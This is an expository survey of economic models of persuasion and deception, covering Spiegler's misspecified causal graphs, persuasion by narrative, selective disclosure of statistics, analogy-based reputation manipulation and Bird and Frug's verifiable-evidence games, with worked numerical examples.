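Under an expansionary policy, the public associates an output of 0.8 with high inflation and −0.2 with low inflation. It hardly ever sees an output of 0 with that policy, but since 0 is closer to −0.2 than to 0.8, it associates 0 with low inflation too. So it expects high inflation only 20 percent of the time, when it actually occurs 40 percent of the time. A forecast of 0.2 produces exactly the outputs in the table, so the pattern is a Berk-Nash steady state. Output stays 0.1 above normal on average.

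If the bank expands in a share α of periods and the noise is very small, the public forecasts αβ instead of β, and the average gain in output is αβ(1 − α). Expanding half the time gives the largest gain, β/4. If the bank also counts each unit of inflation as a loss of θ units of output, its best α falls to (1 − θ)/2.

The bank can keep exploiting the public only if it sometimes chooses the safe policy. In those periods the public forecasts correctly and the bank gains nothing, so in any one of them it would rather expand. But if it always expanded, the public would no longer be confused, its forecast would rise to 0.4, and the bank's gain would vanish. Spiegler points out that the bank's best plan is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the bank would want to abandon it when the time came. The plan works only for an advisor who can commit to it or who cares enough about the future.

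The bank also needs the public to start with the right forecast. Spiegler's proof uses the forecast that suits the bank, but with the same numbers a forecast of 0.7 would also sustain itself. Output would then be 0.3 with high inflation and −0.7 with low inflation. Because 0 is closer to 0.3, the public would associate an output of 0 with high inflation, and its forecast would again be 0.7 (20 percent plus 50 percent). Expanding half the time would then leave average output 0.15 below normal.

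The bank could gain nothing from a public that believed in the causal chain policy → output → inflation. This model is also wrong, since output really depends on inflation, but its graph is perfect.

### A firm that pays for reviews

In the second application, a customer reads a review of a firm's product. Half of all products are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0). The review's score equals the product's quality, plus 1 if the firm sponsored the review, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The customer doesn't know whether the firm sponsored this review, but she has data on past sponsorship. Her estimate of quality is the firm's reputation. She knows that quality and sponsorship both raise scores, but she thinks firms sponsor reviews of good and bad products equally often.

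A score of 2 can come only from a good product and a score of 0 only from a bad one, so the firm can mislead her only through a score of 1. If sponsorship costs c, the firm does best to sponsor nothing when the product is good and to sponsor with frequency 1/2 − c when it is bad.

Suppose sponsorship is free, so the firm sponsors half its bad products. The customer learns from her data that firms sponsor a quarter of reviews. When she sees a score of 1, she compares the probability that the product is good and unsponsored (1/2 × 3/4) with the probability that it is bad and sponsored (1/2 × 1/4), and concludes that it is good with probability 3/4. But the firm never sponsors good products, so she should compare 1/2 with 1/4, which gives a probability of 2/3. Three-quarters of products get a score of 1, so the firm's average reputation is 9/16 instead of the correct 8/16.

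That gain of 1/16 is the most the firm can get. Each extra sponsored review wins over a customer who would have seen a 0, but it adds to the sponsorship in her data, which makes her trust a score of 1 a little less.

Spiegler compares her with two customers whose models are cruder. One thinks that reviews depend only on quality and that firms pay reviewers afterwards, as a tip. The other thinks that quality affects reviews only by changing whether the firm pays. Both models have perfect graphs, so the firm cannot raise its average reputation with either customer. It can fool only her, although she understands best of the three how reviews come about.

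### Where there is nothing to exploit

If all the variables together follow a normal distribution, even a wrong graph produces no average error. The receiver's forecast is then a straight-line function of what she observes. A wrong graph may give the line the wrong slope, but the line still passes through the true averages, so her errors above the average offset her errors below it. Something similar happens in the project example if each feature alone pays 0.50 and the two together pay 1. She would then correctly expect 0.50 on average, however often the features went together. The advisor needs an outcome in which the causes interact, or a policy that isn't a straight-line response to circumstances, such as the bank's switching between two options. In a 2016 draft of the paper, Spiegler found that if inflation equals the bank's policy plus normally distributed noise, the public's forecasts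 are right after every policy.

People with wrong but perfect graphs will rarely bet against each other either. Spiegler considers traders who disagree about how the market works and each pay a tiny cost to trade. Each trader's forecast of her own gains is right on average, and one trader's gain is another's loss. They can't all expect to profit, so almost no one trades.

The theorem also assumes that she looks at one variable before forecasting. If she looks at several, even a perfect graph can mislead her. Suppose a loan is sound exactly when it passes two checks, and a loan passes each check half the time, independently of the other. A lender thinks that soundness causes each result separately. If she sees one check and the loan passes, she correctly estimates a 1/2 chance that it is sound, and her average estimate is 1/4, which is the truth. Now suppose she sees both. She knows that a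 quarter of loans are sound, and that unsound ones pass any given check a third of the time. Since she takes the checks to be independent for unsound loans, she thinks one in nine of them would pass both, when in fact none do. For a loan that passes both she therefore estimates

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 3/4 \times 1/9} = \frac{3}{4},$$

and her average estimate falls to 3/16. An advisor who wanted her to undervalue her loans would show her more evidence.

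Spiegler was struck by how often his analysis led to impossibility results. He concluded that fitting a causal model to true data is enough to limit how far others can exploit a person, even if the model is wrong.

### Why she doesn't check her forecasts

The buyer of projects could catch her error by recording what she pays and receives. After a hundred projects, she has paid about 25 and received about 5. In his 2016 draft, Spiegler acknowledges that a receiver who tested her model against long-run data would refute it, but he assumes that she never tests it.

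His reason is that measuring everything would take too much work. A person with a causal model uses it to answer many different questions about many variables, so she measures a few relationships once and derives forecasts from them as needed. The measured relationships are correct, but she has never checked the forecasts directly, and Spiegler sees no reason in principle why they should be correct too. She could also add her own forecasts to the graph as variables, caused only by what she observes. Spiegler proves that her beliefs about everything else would then match those from some graph without the forecasts, in which every arrow from a forecast starts instead at the variable she observes. Adding the forecasts can still help her. If the public in the central-bank example knew that its forecasts affect output, its model would in effect include an arrow from policy to output, and the bank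 could no longer fool it.

The claim that an advisor can fool a receiver forever is more believable for some receivers than for others. A shopper who reads reviews of hundreds of kinds of products is unlikely to compare average expected quality with average actual quality. Even if she did, the gap in the example is only 1/16, so she would have to learn the true quality of about 250 products before it reached two standard errors. An investor who pays her estimate for every project would see the gap in her bank balance within months. The claim is most believable when the advisor takes little each time, or when the receiver sees the results separately from the forecasts.

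Even if she noticed the gap, she would need a different model to explain it, because the distribution she has fitted already has the smallest KL divergence from the truth of all those that obey her graph. In the project example that divergence is about 0.37 per project, so a rival model with the missing arrow would typically reach odds of 20 to 1 over hers after about eight projects. But if she gives such a model zero probability, Bayes' rule will never lead her to adopt it. The view that receivers' doubts restrain the advisor therefore depends on whether receivers look for rival models.

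### Stories that the advisor supplies

Spiegler's receiver already has a wrong model, but an advisor might be able to supply one himself. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, studied an advisor who cannot change or hide any of the data but can propose a way to interpret them. The receiver has a default interpretation and switches to his if, given her prior, it makes the observed data at least as likely as her default does.

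In one example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor starts out thinking that any success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and by default she assumes, correctly, that the rate has stayed the same. She then gives the next startup a 57 percent chance of success. The advisor tells her that the entrepreneur has changed and that only the last three startups count, which raises her estimate to 80 percent. His story also fits the record better, because two failures followed by three successes have a probability of 8.3 percent under his story and 1.7 percent under the true model. Random sequences contain accidental patterns, and a story made up afterwards can fit those patterns better than the true model does.

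More data doesn't necessarily protect her. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads in about half of ten thousand tosses, and the last three were heads. If the coin hasn't changed, three heads had a probability of about 1/8. If it changed just before them and every rate of heads was again equally likely, they had a probability of 1/4. The advisor's story that the coin changed fits the data better, so she believes it and expects heads next time with a probability of 80 percent. In a long sequence, he gets this opportunity after one toss in eight, however long she has been watching. Schwartzstein and Sunderam found that an advisor who can keep revising his story as new data arrive still benefits, sometimes more than he would with a single set of data.

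An advisor's story is limited by the need to fit the data at least as well as the client's own. Suppose a broker wants a client to buy an actively managed fund that had high returns last year. The client knows that 20 percent of such funds are good, and he buys if he thinks this one has at least a 50 percent chance of being good. By default, he believes that three-quarters of good funds and a quarter of bad ones have high returns in a given year. High returns then have a probability of 35 percent, and he puts the chance that this fund is good at 43 percent. If the broker claims that only good funds have high returns, the probability of high returns falls to 20 percent, and he rejects her story because it fits worse than his own. The best she can do is to say that every good fund and 18.75 percent of bad ones have high returns. This keeps the probability of high returns at 35 percent, so her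 story fits as well as his, and he puts the chance that the fund is good at 57 percent and buys.

No story can raise a belief above the prior divided by the probability that the default model gives to the data, here 0.20/0.35, or about 57 percent. If the client's default model had given high returns a probability of 90 percent, no story could have raised his belief above 22 percent. So an advisor can change a receiver's beliefs most when the receiver's own model explains the data badly. Competition between advisors limits this influence, because each has to offer a story that fits the data better than the others', and a story that makes the data unsurprising gives receivers little reason to change their minds. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that competing advisors tend to leave receivers close to their priors, so receivers may also ignore evidence they should have learned from.

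Their results depend on receivers who don't allow for the advisor's freedom to choose his story after seeing the data. An investor who kept a record of such stories would find that the coins they described as "newly biased" towards heads came up heads half the time.

### True statistics, selectively supplied

An advisor can also mislead using only true statistics if he chooses which ones the receiver gets. *Strategic Interpretations* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, 2019) studies a sender whose messages have several parts. With each message he releases accurate data on how some of the parts relate to the truth, and the receiver can interpret only those parts.

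Suppose that a third of funds are good and that every fund has two ratings. Good funds get two favourable ratings. Bad funds get one favourable and one unfavourable, and the advisor picks at random which is which. Along with each fund's ratings, he gives the receiver the full record for one rating, always a favourable one. It tells her, truthfully, that all good funds and half of bad funds get a favourable rating there. She works out the chance that the fund is good as

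$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 2/3 \times 1/2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

which is just enough for her to buy. She can see the unfavourable rating beside it, but has no data on what it means. She buys every fund, though two in three are bad. Had she known the whole pattern, the advisor could have sold her at most two-thirds of them.

In the courtroom example, the probability of guilt was 0.3 and the prosecutor could win convictions in at most 60 percent of cases. With two-part messages and selective records he could win 90 percent, and with three parts, 100 percent. Eliaz and colleagues show that the share of good cases an advisor needs to persuade a receiver every time falls very fast as messages gain parts. With ten parts, he needs only one good case in 253 if he can release the joint record of any five parts, and about one in eleven if he can release the record of only one part at a time.

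Unlike the central bank, this advisor needs no self-restraint, because the receiver says yes to every message and he is never tempted to send a different one. She would also learn nothing from which record he releases, because he releases each equally often for good and bad funds. She would need the record of both ratings together.

Receivers who understand the whole pattern can protect the others if there are enough of them. With two-part messages, the advisor goes back to the ordinary courtroom strategy if at least half of receivers understand the pattern. With ten-part messages, he does so only if more than 99.6 percent do. Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen (2021), in *Persuasion with endogenous misspecified beliefs*, study a related trick in which the advisor blacks out parts of his messages, and the receiver knows how the advisor writes them but not how he chooses what to black out.

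In *Strategic Interpretations* each receiver decides once, using data from earlier receivers. Someone who bought many funds and tallied the results would find that a third were good, when she had expected half. Here too, the tally would expose the advisor, although every record he released was true.

### Stories that must be coherent

Ispano (2023), in *The perils of a coherent narrative*, studies a receiver who accepts a story only when it gets the frequency of each kind of news right. She knows how often investments are good and how often each kind of news arrives, but has no data on how the two are related. The advisor must tell his story before the news comes, so it has to cover every kind of news. Her beliefs must then average out to her prior, as they would with a perfect graph.

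Suppose that 30 percent of investments are good, that an investor invests when she thinks the chance of a good investment is at least one half, and that the news about an investment is right 75 percent of the time. Good news then comes 40 percent of the time and bad news 60 percent. If she understood the news, she would invest only after good news and make the right choice 75 percent of the time. Her advisor wants her to invest as often as possible, so he tries to get her to invest after bad news, which is more common. He tells her that half the investments with bad news are good and that none of those with good news are. This is consistent with everything she knows, since half of 60 percent is 30 percent. She therefore invests only after bad news and makes the right choice 25 percent of the time.

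If he could wait for the news and then tell her whatever suited him, he would have her invest every time, and she would be right 30 percent of the time. If she insists on a coherent story, he can't get more than the 60 percent that the prosecutor got, but in this case she ends up worse off than if she believed whatever he told her. She would do better with the coherent story if the news were right less than 70 percent of the time.

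*Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2023) shows that if an advisor offers several stories in advance and the receiver adopts whichever one best fits the news that arrives, her beliefs no longer have to average out to her prior.

Being open to the advisor's interpretation can even help the receiver. In Ichihashi and Meng's *The Design and Interpretation of Information* (2021), the advisor both designs the investigation and interprets its result. His interpretation distorts her decision, but because he can interpret the result, he chooses a more informative investigation. When the extra information helps her more than the distortion hurts her, both of them gain.

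Ispano's receiver would realize that her advisor's story is false if she could match past news with past results, because the investments she makes after bad news succeed one time in eight, not one in two as he promised. Ispano has in mind people who lack this record, such as inexperienced investors, the public reading health indicators in an unprecedented pandemic, or readers of empirical studies who have no training in statistics.

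## How an advisor can exploit a wrong model of the advisor

The receivers who overpaid for projects or misread inflation were wrong about the world. A receiver can also understand the world well and be wrong about her advisor. For instance, she may know exactly how often advisors like him tell the truth without knowing that they lie when lying benefits them most.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, define deception as choosing one's actions so that someone else draws a false inference, in order to take advantage of it. They illustrate it with the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. The mother goat tells her kids that they can recognise the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. The kids turn him away twice, each time telling him which test he failed. He softens his voice and whitens his feet, and the third time they open the door. A visitor with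 a soft voice and white feet is generally unlikely to be a wolf, but the kids don't take into account that they have told this visitor what they look for.

Social psychologists call this kind of mistake the fundamental attribution error. People explain others' behavior by character and underrate the influence of the situation. Ettinger and Jehiel cite a 1977 experiment in which some participants made up hard quiz questions and others had to answer them. The answerers consistently thought they were less able than the questioners, although the questioners had drawn the questions from their own special knowledge.

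### What an average leaves out

Many people believe that someone who looks them in the eye is unlikely to be lying. Ettinger and Jehiel show how a manipulative person can exploit this belief. Suppose that half of all people are manipulative and slightly dislike eye contact, while the other half slightly enjoy it. In 80 percent of encounters nothing is at stake, so manipulative people look away. In the other 20 percent, the receiver can do the other person a favour, and she will if she thinks there is at least an 80 percent chance that he isn't manipulative. In those encounters, manipulative people look her in the eye too.

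She knows how often each kind of person makes eye contact, but only over all encounters together. Manipulative people do so 20 percent of the time and the others always do. When somebody looks her in the eye, she puts the chance that he isn't manipulative at

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.83,$$

and does him the favour. But everybody makes eye contact when there is a favour to gain, so it tells her nothing, and the chance is still one half.

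Manipulative people can do this only because they have nothing to gain in most encounters. Like the central bank that sometimes had to choose the safe policy, they are trusted because of the occasions when they don't cheat. If favours were at stake in more than a quarter of encounters and all manipulative people made eye contact each time, her belief would fall below 80 percent and she would stop doing favours. Some of them would therefore have to look away even when they wanted something. She would then do favours only often enough to make up for the discomfort of eye contact, so manipulative people would gain nothing overall.

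### Honest where it is cheap

Ettinger and Jehiel apply their theory to a monitoring game and two simple bargaining games. An advisor who bargains with the receiver can exploit the receiver's wrong model by being honest about small things and lying about a large one.

Suppose an art dealer offers a collector four minor pieces and then a major one, and says whether each is genuine. After each purchase, an expert tells her whether the dealer was honest. Three dealers in ten are always honest. The rest are opportunists, who are honest about the four minor pieces, where a lie would earn them little, and lie about the major one. The collector will buy the major piece only if she thinks the dealer is at least 90 percent likely to be telling the truth.

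She knows how often each kind of dealer is honest, but she doesn't keep separate figures for minor and major pieces. Opportunists are honest in four sales out of five, so she expects an opportunist to tell the truth 80 percent of the time about anything. At the start she puts the chance of an honest statement at 86 percent, which isn't enough. Each honest sale makes her more confident that he isn't an opportunist. By her reckoning, an opportunist would be honest four times in a row with a probability of only 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, so after four honest sales she thinks there is a 51 percent chance that the dealer is one of the honest ones. She then expects the truth about the major piece with a probability of

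$$0.51 + 0.49 \times 0.8 = 0.90,$$

slightly more than she requires, and buys. The true probability is 30 percent.

If he had lied about a minor piece, she would have known that he was an opportunist, expected him to tell the truth with a probability of 80 percent, and not bought the major piece. So he makes the large sale because he was honest in the small ones. If there were nine minor pieces for every major one, opportunists would be honest in 90 percent of sales, and she would buy even from a man she knew to be an opportunist. This is because her average gives every sale the same weight, however much money is at stake.

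If every opportunist were honest about minor pieces, a collector who understood this would learn nothing from those honest sales and would refuse the major piece. Opportunists would then have little reason to be honest about the minor ones. In the equilibrium that standard theory predicts, only about one opportunist in 21 would reach the major piece with a clean record, just few enough for the collector to be willing to buy. She would buy just often enough to make a clean record and an early lie worth the same to an opportunist. Ettinger and Jehiel make the same point about eye contact, where nobody can be exploited if people draw correct inferences and manipulators are indifferent between their options.

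### Why people lump situations together

Jehiel, in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, gives the general form of this reasoning. A person sorts situations into *analogy classes* and learns only the average behaviour within each class. Suppose that situation h comes up with frequency P(h) and that the other party behaves honestly in it with probability σ(h). She then expects honesty everywhere in the class with probability

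$$\beta = \frac{\sum_h P(h)\,\sigma(h)}{\sum_h P(h)}.$$

The collector puts all sales in one class, so β for an opportunist is (4 × 1 + 1 × 0)/5, or 80 percent. Each situation is weighted by how often it occurs, so her expectations in rare situations depend largely on behaviour in common ones.

In the steady state, β is correct and everybody acts optimally given the averages they know. This is close to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. If the collector considers only dealers who are equally honest in every sale, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the opportunists' record is honest 80 percent of the time. With more data, she would estimate that figure more precisely but still not learn how honesty varies from sale to sale.

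Jehiel offers three reasons why people might reason this way. The statistics that others pass on to them may already be coarse, as when a newcomer hears only that a firm is "usually reliable". People may overlook the less salient features of a situation. They may also pool their data on purpose, to learn faster. No situation recurs in exactly the same form, so everyone who learns from experience has to pool some of it.

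The theory's weakness is that it doesn't predict which classes people use. Jehiel says essentially all applications so far take them as given. The result depends heavily on them, because a collector who kept separate averages for minor and major pieces would be safe. She would know that opportunists always lie about major pieces, and that four honest minor sales don't rule out an opportunist.

### Building, spending and manipulating a reputation

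The dealer meets each collector for five sales, whereas the advisor in Jehiel and Samuelson's *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning* (2012) deals only once with each of an endless series of receivers. He is either rational or a mechanical type who follows the same rule in every period, which may be to act at random with fixed probabilities. Receivers know each type's average behaviour but not how it varies with what has happened before. Jehiel and Samuelson find that the rational advisor first builds up or spends a reputation, depending on the circumstances, and then manipulates it.

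The stages are clear in a version of the trust game from Pei's *Trust and Betrayals* (2020). Each month the advisor publishes a careful or careless recommendation. Care lowers his payoff by 0.4, and he gains 1 if that month's receiver follows the recommendation. She gains 1 from following a careful recommendation, loses 1 from following a careless one, and gets nothing if she ignores him. She therefore follows him if she thinks the chance of care is at least one half. Afterwards everyone sees whether he was careful.

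Receivers think he may be one of three kinds of advisor:

- a diligent one, who is careful 80 percent of the time;
- a sloppy one, who is careful 20 percent of the time;
- a strategic one, who is careful 50 percent of the time on average.

The strategic kind leaves the forecast at one half, so a receiver follows whenever she thinks the advisor is at least as likely to be diligent as sloppy. Each careful recommendation multiplies the odds of diligent against sloppy by four, and each careless one divides them by four. Suppose the advisor is in fact strategic and starts with a bad reputation.

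| Month | Odds, diligent to sloppy | Receiver | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 16 | ignores him | careful |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | ignores him | careful |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | follows | careful |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | follows | careless |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | follows | careful |
| 6 | 4 to 1 | follows | careless |

He builds a reputation for three months, then alternates between careful and careless months. Every receiver from month 3 on follows him, and he earns 0.6 in careful months and 1 in careless ones, or 0.8 on average. If the odds had started at 16 to 1 in his favour, he would have used up the surplus by being careless in the first two months, then alternated in the same way. Over an endless career he is careful exactly half the time, so receivers' belief about strategic advisors is correct.

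Receivers also become increasingly certain that he is strategic, because neither of the mechanical types would produce such an even record. This doesn't help them, because all they know about strategic advisors is that they are careful half the time. Following him earns them nothing on average, which is about what they expect. But anyone who looked at the order of his recommendations would see that a careful one always comes after a careless one, and would gain 1 each time by following him only in the careful months.

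### Earning more than a fixed strategy allows

An advisor's *Stackelberg payoff* is the most he could earn by publicly committing to a fixed strategy. In the trust game, he would commit to being careful with probability one half each month. Receivers would then be just willing to follow him, and he would earn 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. He can earn the same by alternating, without commitment.

Jehiel and Samuelson prove that in some games the limit on what the advisor can earn from receivers who reason by analogy is strictly higher than this. One example is a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each month the receiver decides whether to pay for a check on the recommendation. If she checks a careful one or leaves a careless one unchecked, he wins 1 from her. Otherwise she wins 1 from him. His best fixed strategy is again to be careful half the time, which earns him zero on average.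 If he were careful more often, she would never check, and if less often, she would always check.

Suppose receivers now consider the same three kinds of advisor, with diligent and sloppy equally likely at first. A receiver doesn't check if she thinks the advisor is at least as likely to be careful as careless. In the first month the receiver doesn't check, so the advisor is careless and wins. The odds move to 4 to 1 in favour of sloppy, so the next receiver checks. He is careful and wins again, and the odds return to even. This cycle repeats, so he wins every month and is still careful exactly half the time.

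The advisor gains because he can predict from his own record what the next receiver will do, and then choose the opposite of what she is prepared for. Receivers know only his average behaviour, which doesn't show how well he timed it. Ettinger and Jehiel point out that reputation has no role in the standard theory of games of this kind. A rational opponent can guarantee herself the value of the game whatever the other side does, so a commitment is worth nothing. When receivers know only averages, a reputation becomes valuable even in these games, which Ettinger and Jehiel think fits what people commonly say about poker.

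This advisor would be easier to catch than the one in the trust game. His receivers lose every month although they expect to win at least half the time, so anyone who collected ten results would be suspicious. But each receiver plays only once, and if her predecessors tell her only how often he was careful, she has no reason to doubt what she knows.

### What correct predictions rule out

Pei's receivers understand the advisor's strategy. They may not know his cost of care, but their forecast each month is right given what they know. If they know his cost, he can't profit from alternating between careful and careless months, because they would ignore him in the careless ones. They follow him only if he is careful with probability at least one half, so whenever they follow him, being careful is among his best choices. He would therefore lose nothing by being careful every time, which would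 earn him at most 0.6 a month.

He can do better if they are unsure of his cost. Suppose they think it could be 0.2 or 0.4, and it is really 0.4. Pei proves that an advisor with the lowest possible cost can't earn more than he would if receivers knew it, here 0.8, because there is no more reliable kind of advisor for him to imitate. This limits the other advisor too. Say that receivers follow the advisor with a cost of 0.4 in a share m of months, and that he is careless in half of those, the most that receivers will put up with in the long run. An advisor with a cost of 0.2 who copied him would earn 0.9 in an average month in which receivers follow, or 0.9m overall. Since he can't earn more than 0.8, m is at most 8/9, and the advisor with a cost of 0.4 earns at most 8/9 × 0.8, or 0.71. In general, if θ is the advisor's cost, θ<sub>1</sub> the lowest cost that receivers think possible, and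 γ the smallest chance of care at which they follow, a patient advisor's highest payoff is close to

$$(1-\gamma\theta)\,\frac{1-\theta_1}{1-\gamma\theta_1}.$$

The first factor is the Stackelberg payoff, and the second is always below one.

| What receivers know about an advisor whose cost is 0.4 | The most he can earn per month |
|---|---|
| His cost and his strategy | 0.60 |
| His strategy, and that his cost is 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.71 |
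| Only the average behaviour of each kind of advisor | 0.80 |

Pei attributes the difference between his results and Jehiel and Samuelson's to what receivers can predict. His receivers correctly predict the advisor's average behaviour in every period, while receivers who reason by analogy correctly predict only his average across all periods. Both require him to be careful half the time, but receivers who reason by analogy never punish predictable carelessness by ignoring him.

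The other difference is how long the manipulation lasts. With receivers who reason by analogy, it never ends. In Pei's model, an advisor with a high cost gives receivers some evidence about his cost when he profits from carelessness, and he can rebuild his reputation only because advisors with a low cost are sometimes careless too. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, he can keep profiting and rebuilding for longer the more patient he is, but only for a finite time. After that, he is careful whenever receivers follow him.

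In the trust game, a wrong model of the advisor adds relatively little to his earnings. If receivers thought his cost could be as low as 0.02, he could earn up to 0.79 from them even if they understood his strategy perfectly. Their slight belief that he may be nearly incorruptible earns him almost as much as their ignorance of his timing. In the game of checks, the wrong model adds far more, because a receiver who understood him would never lose on average.

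Pei cites research by Dellarocas and by Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, who report that buyers in online markets usually judge a seller by the average of past ratings, and that one recent bad rating hardly affects the sales or prices of a seller with many good ones. Pei takes this as support for his model, in which reputations change gradually. But buyers who look only at averages would behave the same way, so these findings don't show whether buyers understand when a seller is likely to cheat.

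### Getting her to believe in the wrong advisor

The collector and the monthly receivers never consider that an advisor's behaviour might depend on the occasion. The receiver in *Strategically Controlling Worldviews*, a 2025 working paper by Ba, Dmitriev, Hang and Papazyan, does consider it. As Ko describes the paper, this receiver is unsure whether the sender is biased and compares the true model, in which he discloses selectively, with a false one, in which he discloses everything. She switches between them according to the Bayes factor, and the biased sender tries to get her to settle on the false one. Ko's own sender instead wants his receivers to keep the correct model.

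A receiver may never learn the true model of her advisor if a false one predicts the same reports. Suppose an advisor passes on customers' experiences with a treatment that helps half of them. He forwards every good report and half of the bad ones, so two-thirds of the reports that reach the receiver are good. She would see the same mixture if he forwarded everything and the treatment helped two-thirds of customers. The KL divergence between the true distribution of reports and the one this false explanation predicts is zero, so no number of reports will give her evidence against it.

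The history of reports can even be more likely under the false model than under the true one. Suppose the false model is specific and claims that two-thirds of customers benefit. The true model says that half of them benefit, but it gives equal probability to the advisor hiding a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the bad reports. As reports accumulate, they rule out a quarter and nine-tenths, on which the true model had put two-thirds of its probability. The history therefore ends up three times as likely under the false model, and stays that way. If she changes models whenever the rival is more than twice as likely, she will end up with the false one. Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* proves more generally that a wrong model can persist against the correct one despite infinite data, and that a simple wrong model with a firmly concentrated prior can be more robust than a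 complicated correct one.

The false model starts to lose support when she sees results that the advisor hasn't selected. If she gives the treatment to people herself, half of them benefit, but the false model predicts two-thirds. The divergence between the true and false models is about 0.06 per person. Although the false model is three times as likely at first, after about 70 people the true model would typically be 20 times as likely as the false one. The advisor can keep her in the false model for good only if she rarely learns what happened to the people she treated, or if he controls that information as well.

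## The view that control over the evidence is enough

The advisor who hid bad reports about a treatment needed a receiver who might believe that he hid nothing. Bird and Frug's receiver, by contrast, knows what the advisor is free to choose and how he chooses, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly. The advisor must give her one true piece of evidence in every period, forever, so he can't lie or keep quiet. Bird and Frug find that he can still stop her from learning if each piece of evidence is weak enough.

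### One true report out of two

Suppose a receiver wants to know whether an advisor is good or bad. Each month an independent examiner grades two of the advisor's recommendations, pass or fail, and sends both grades only to the advisor, who must show the receiver exactly one. Each recommendation passes independently, with probability θ<sub>G</sub> if the advisor is good and a lower probability θ<sub>B</sub> if he is bad.

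The advisor has a choice only when the two grades differ. If he then always shows the fail, the receiver sees a pass only when both recommendations passed, which has probability θ². If he always shows the pass, she sees one unless both failed, which has probability 1 − (1 − θ)², or 2θ − θ². By mixing the two he can produce any rate in between. A good and a bad advisor can therefore produce the same reports if the lowest rate open to the good one is no higher than the highest rate open to the bad one:

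$$\theta_G^2 \le 2\theta_B - \theta_B^2.$$

Bird and Frug call this condition Keeping in the Dark. If each grade is right with the same probability φ for both kinds of advisor, then θ<sub>G</sub> = φ and θ<sub>B</sub> = 1 − φ. The condition becomes φ² ≤ 1 − φ², so φ can be at most 1/√2, or about 0.707.

| Accuracy of a grade | Passes a good advisor can show | Passes a bad advisor can show |
|---|---|---|
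| 0.6 | 36% to 84% | 16% to 64% |
| 0.8 | 64% to 96% | 4% to 36% |

Suppose the accuracy is 0.6, and the good advisor shows the pass in 29 percent of the months when he has a choice, while the bad one shows it in 71 percent. Both then report a pass half the time. Every report is true, but the receiver learns nothing from any number of them.

The advisor benefits from having to show exactly one grade. Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that when an advisor may show as much verifiable evidence as he likes, and the receiver knows that he wants to look good, he ends up disclosing everything. An advisor with two passes would then show both, so she would take a single pass to mean that the other grade was a fail. Under the one-grade rule, when he shows a pass, she can't tell whether the hidden grade is a pass or a fail. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), an advisor who picks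 observations from a large data set can likewise make his selection look like the data she would expect in a better state.

The threshold of 0.707 depends on how many grades he can choose from. If he picked one grade out of n, the condition would be φⁿ ≤ 1/2. With four grades the threshold rises to 0.84, so grades that are right four times in five would no longer guarantee that she learns.

### Winning acceptance from a receiver who understands

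In the first application, the advisor knows whether he is good and wants the receiver to accept him in as many months as possible. She accepts him whenever she thinks he is likely enough to be good. This example uses the courtroom numbers, a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, and assumes the grades have an accuracy of 0.6.

The obvious strategy is to show a pass whenever he has one, which Bird and Frug call sanitising. She knows that both kinds of advisor do this, so a pass multiplies the odds that he is good by only 0.84/0.64, or 1.31, while a fail multiplies them by 0.16/0.36, or 0.44. If he sanitised forever, she would learn the truth, because good advisors would show 84 percent passes and bad ones 64 percent. So he sanitises only until her belief that he is good reaches 0.5. After that, both kinds of advisor report passes half the time, so her belief stops changing. If the first four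 results he shows are passes, for example, it rises to 0.56 and stays there.

Neither kind of advisor wants to depart from this. While she is rejecting him, a pass brings acceptance closer, and once she accepts him, nothing he shows can change her mind. She eventually accepts every good advisor. She either accepts a bad one too or sees so many fails that her belief that he is good sinks towards zero.

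Her beliefs must still average 0.3, so the share of advisors she accepts is 0.3 divided by her average belief when she accepts them. The sanitised pass that takes her belief over the threshold can't raise it above 0.57, so she accepts between 53 and 60 percent of advisors. If she had learned the truth, she would have accepted 30 percent.

To get closer to 60 percent, the advisor must bring her belief to exactly 0.5. After two passes it is 0.425, but a sanitised pass raises it to exactly 0.5 only from 0.432, so he needs a small step first. When a good advisor's grades differ, he shows the fail 37 percent of the time. This makes a pass weaker evidence that he is good, and it raises her belief to exactly 0.432.

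A good advisor would normally prefer to show the pass. To make him indifferent, a pass in that month is followed by a waiting phase, in which the reports carry no information and she keeps rejecting him. He can't shorten the wait, because she ignores whatever he shows. A bad advisor still strictly prefers to show the pass, since he expects fewer passes later. Bird and Frug prove that if the advisor can repeat this step enough times, the acceptance rate gets arbitrarily close to 60 percent. The prosecutor reached the same figure, but he could design his own investigation and commit to it in advance, while this advisor has no control over the grades and does whatever is best for him each month. At 60 percent the receiver, like the judge, would gain nothing from the reports.

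The strategy doesn't reach the bound for every prior. If she starts between 0.432 and 0.5, a sanitised pass in the first month already gets him accepted, so he can't fit in a wait beforehand. Bird and Frug prove that the advisor can't get arbitrarily close to the bound for these priors. If she starts at 0.5 or above, he freezes her belief in the first month and she accepts him forever.

This is the best equilibrium for the advisor, but the parties need not play it. Good and bad advisors must agree on when to mix and how long to wait, and they may need a public lottery to set the wait. Sanitising and then freezing is much simpler, and in this example it secures at least 53 of the 60 points.

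### An advisor who starts out knowing nothing

The advisor seems to need to know the state in order to match reports across the two states. To see how much he needs to know, Bird and Frug study a politician and a bureaucrat who don't know at first whether a Green or a Blue reform is right. The politician wants to find out, and she will enact one of them, irreversibly, once she is sure enough. The bureaucrat would have to carry out the reform and prefers to leave things as they are. Each month he sees two draws, each of which points to the right reform with probability 0.6, and he must show her one.

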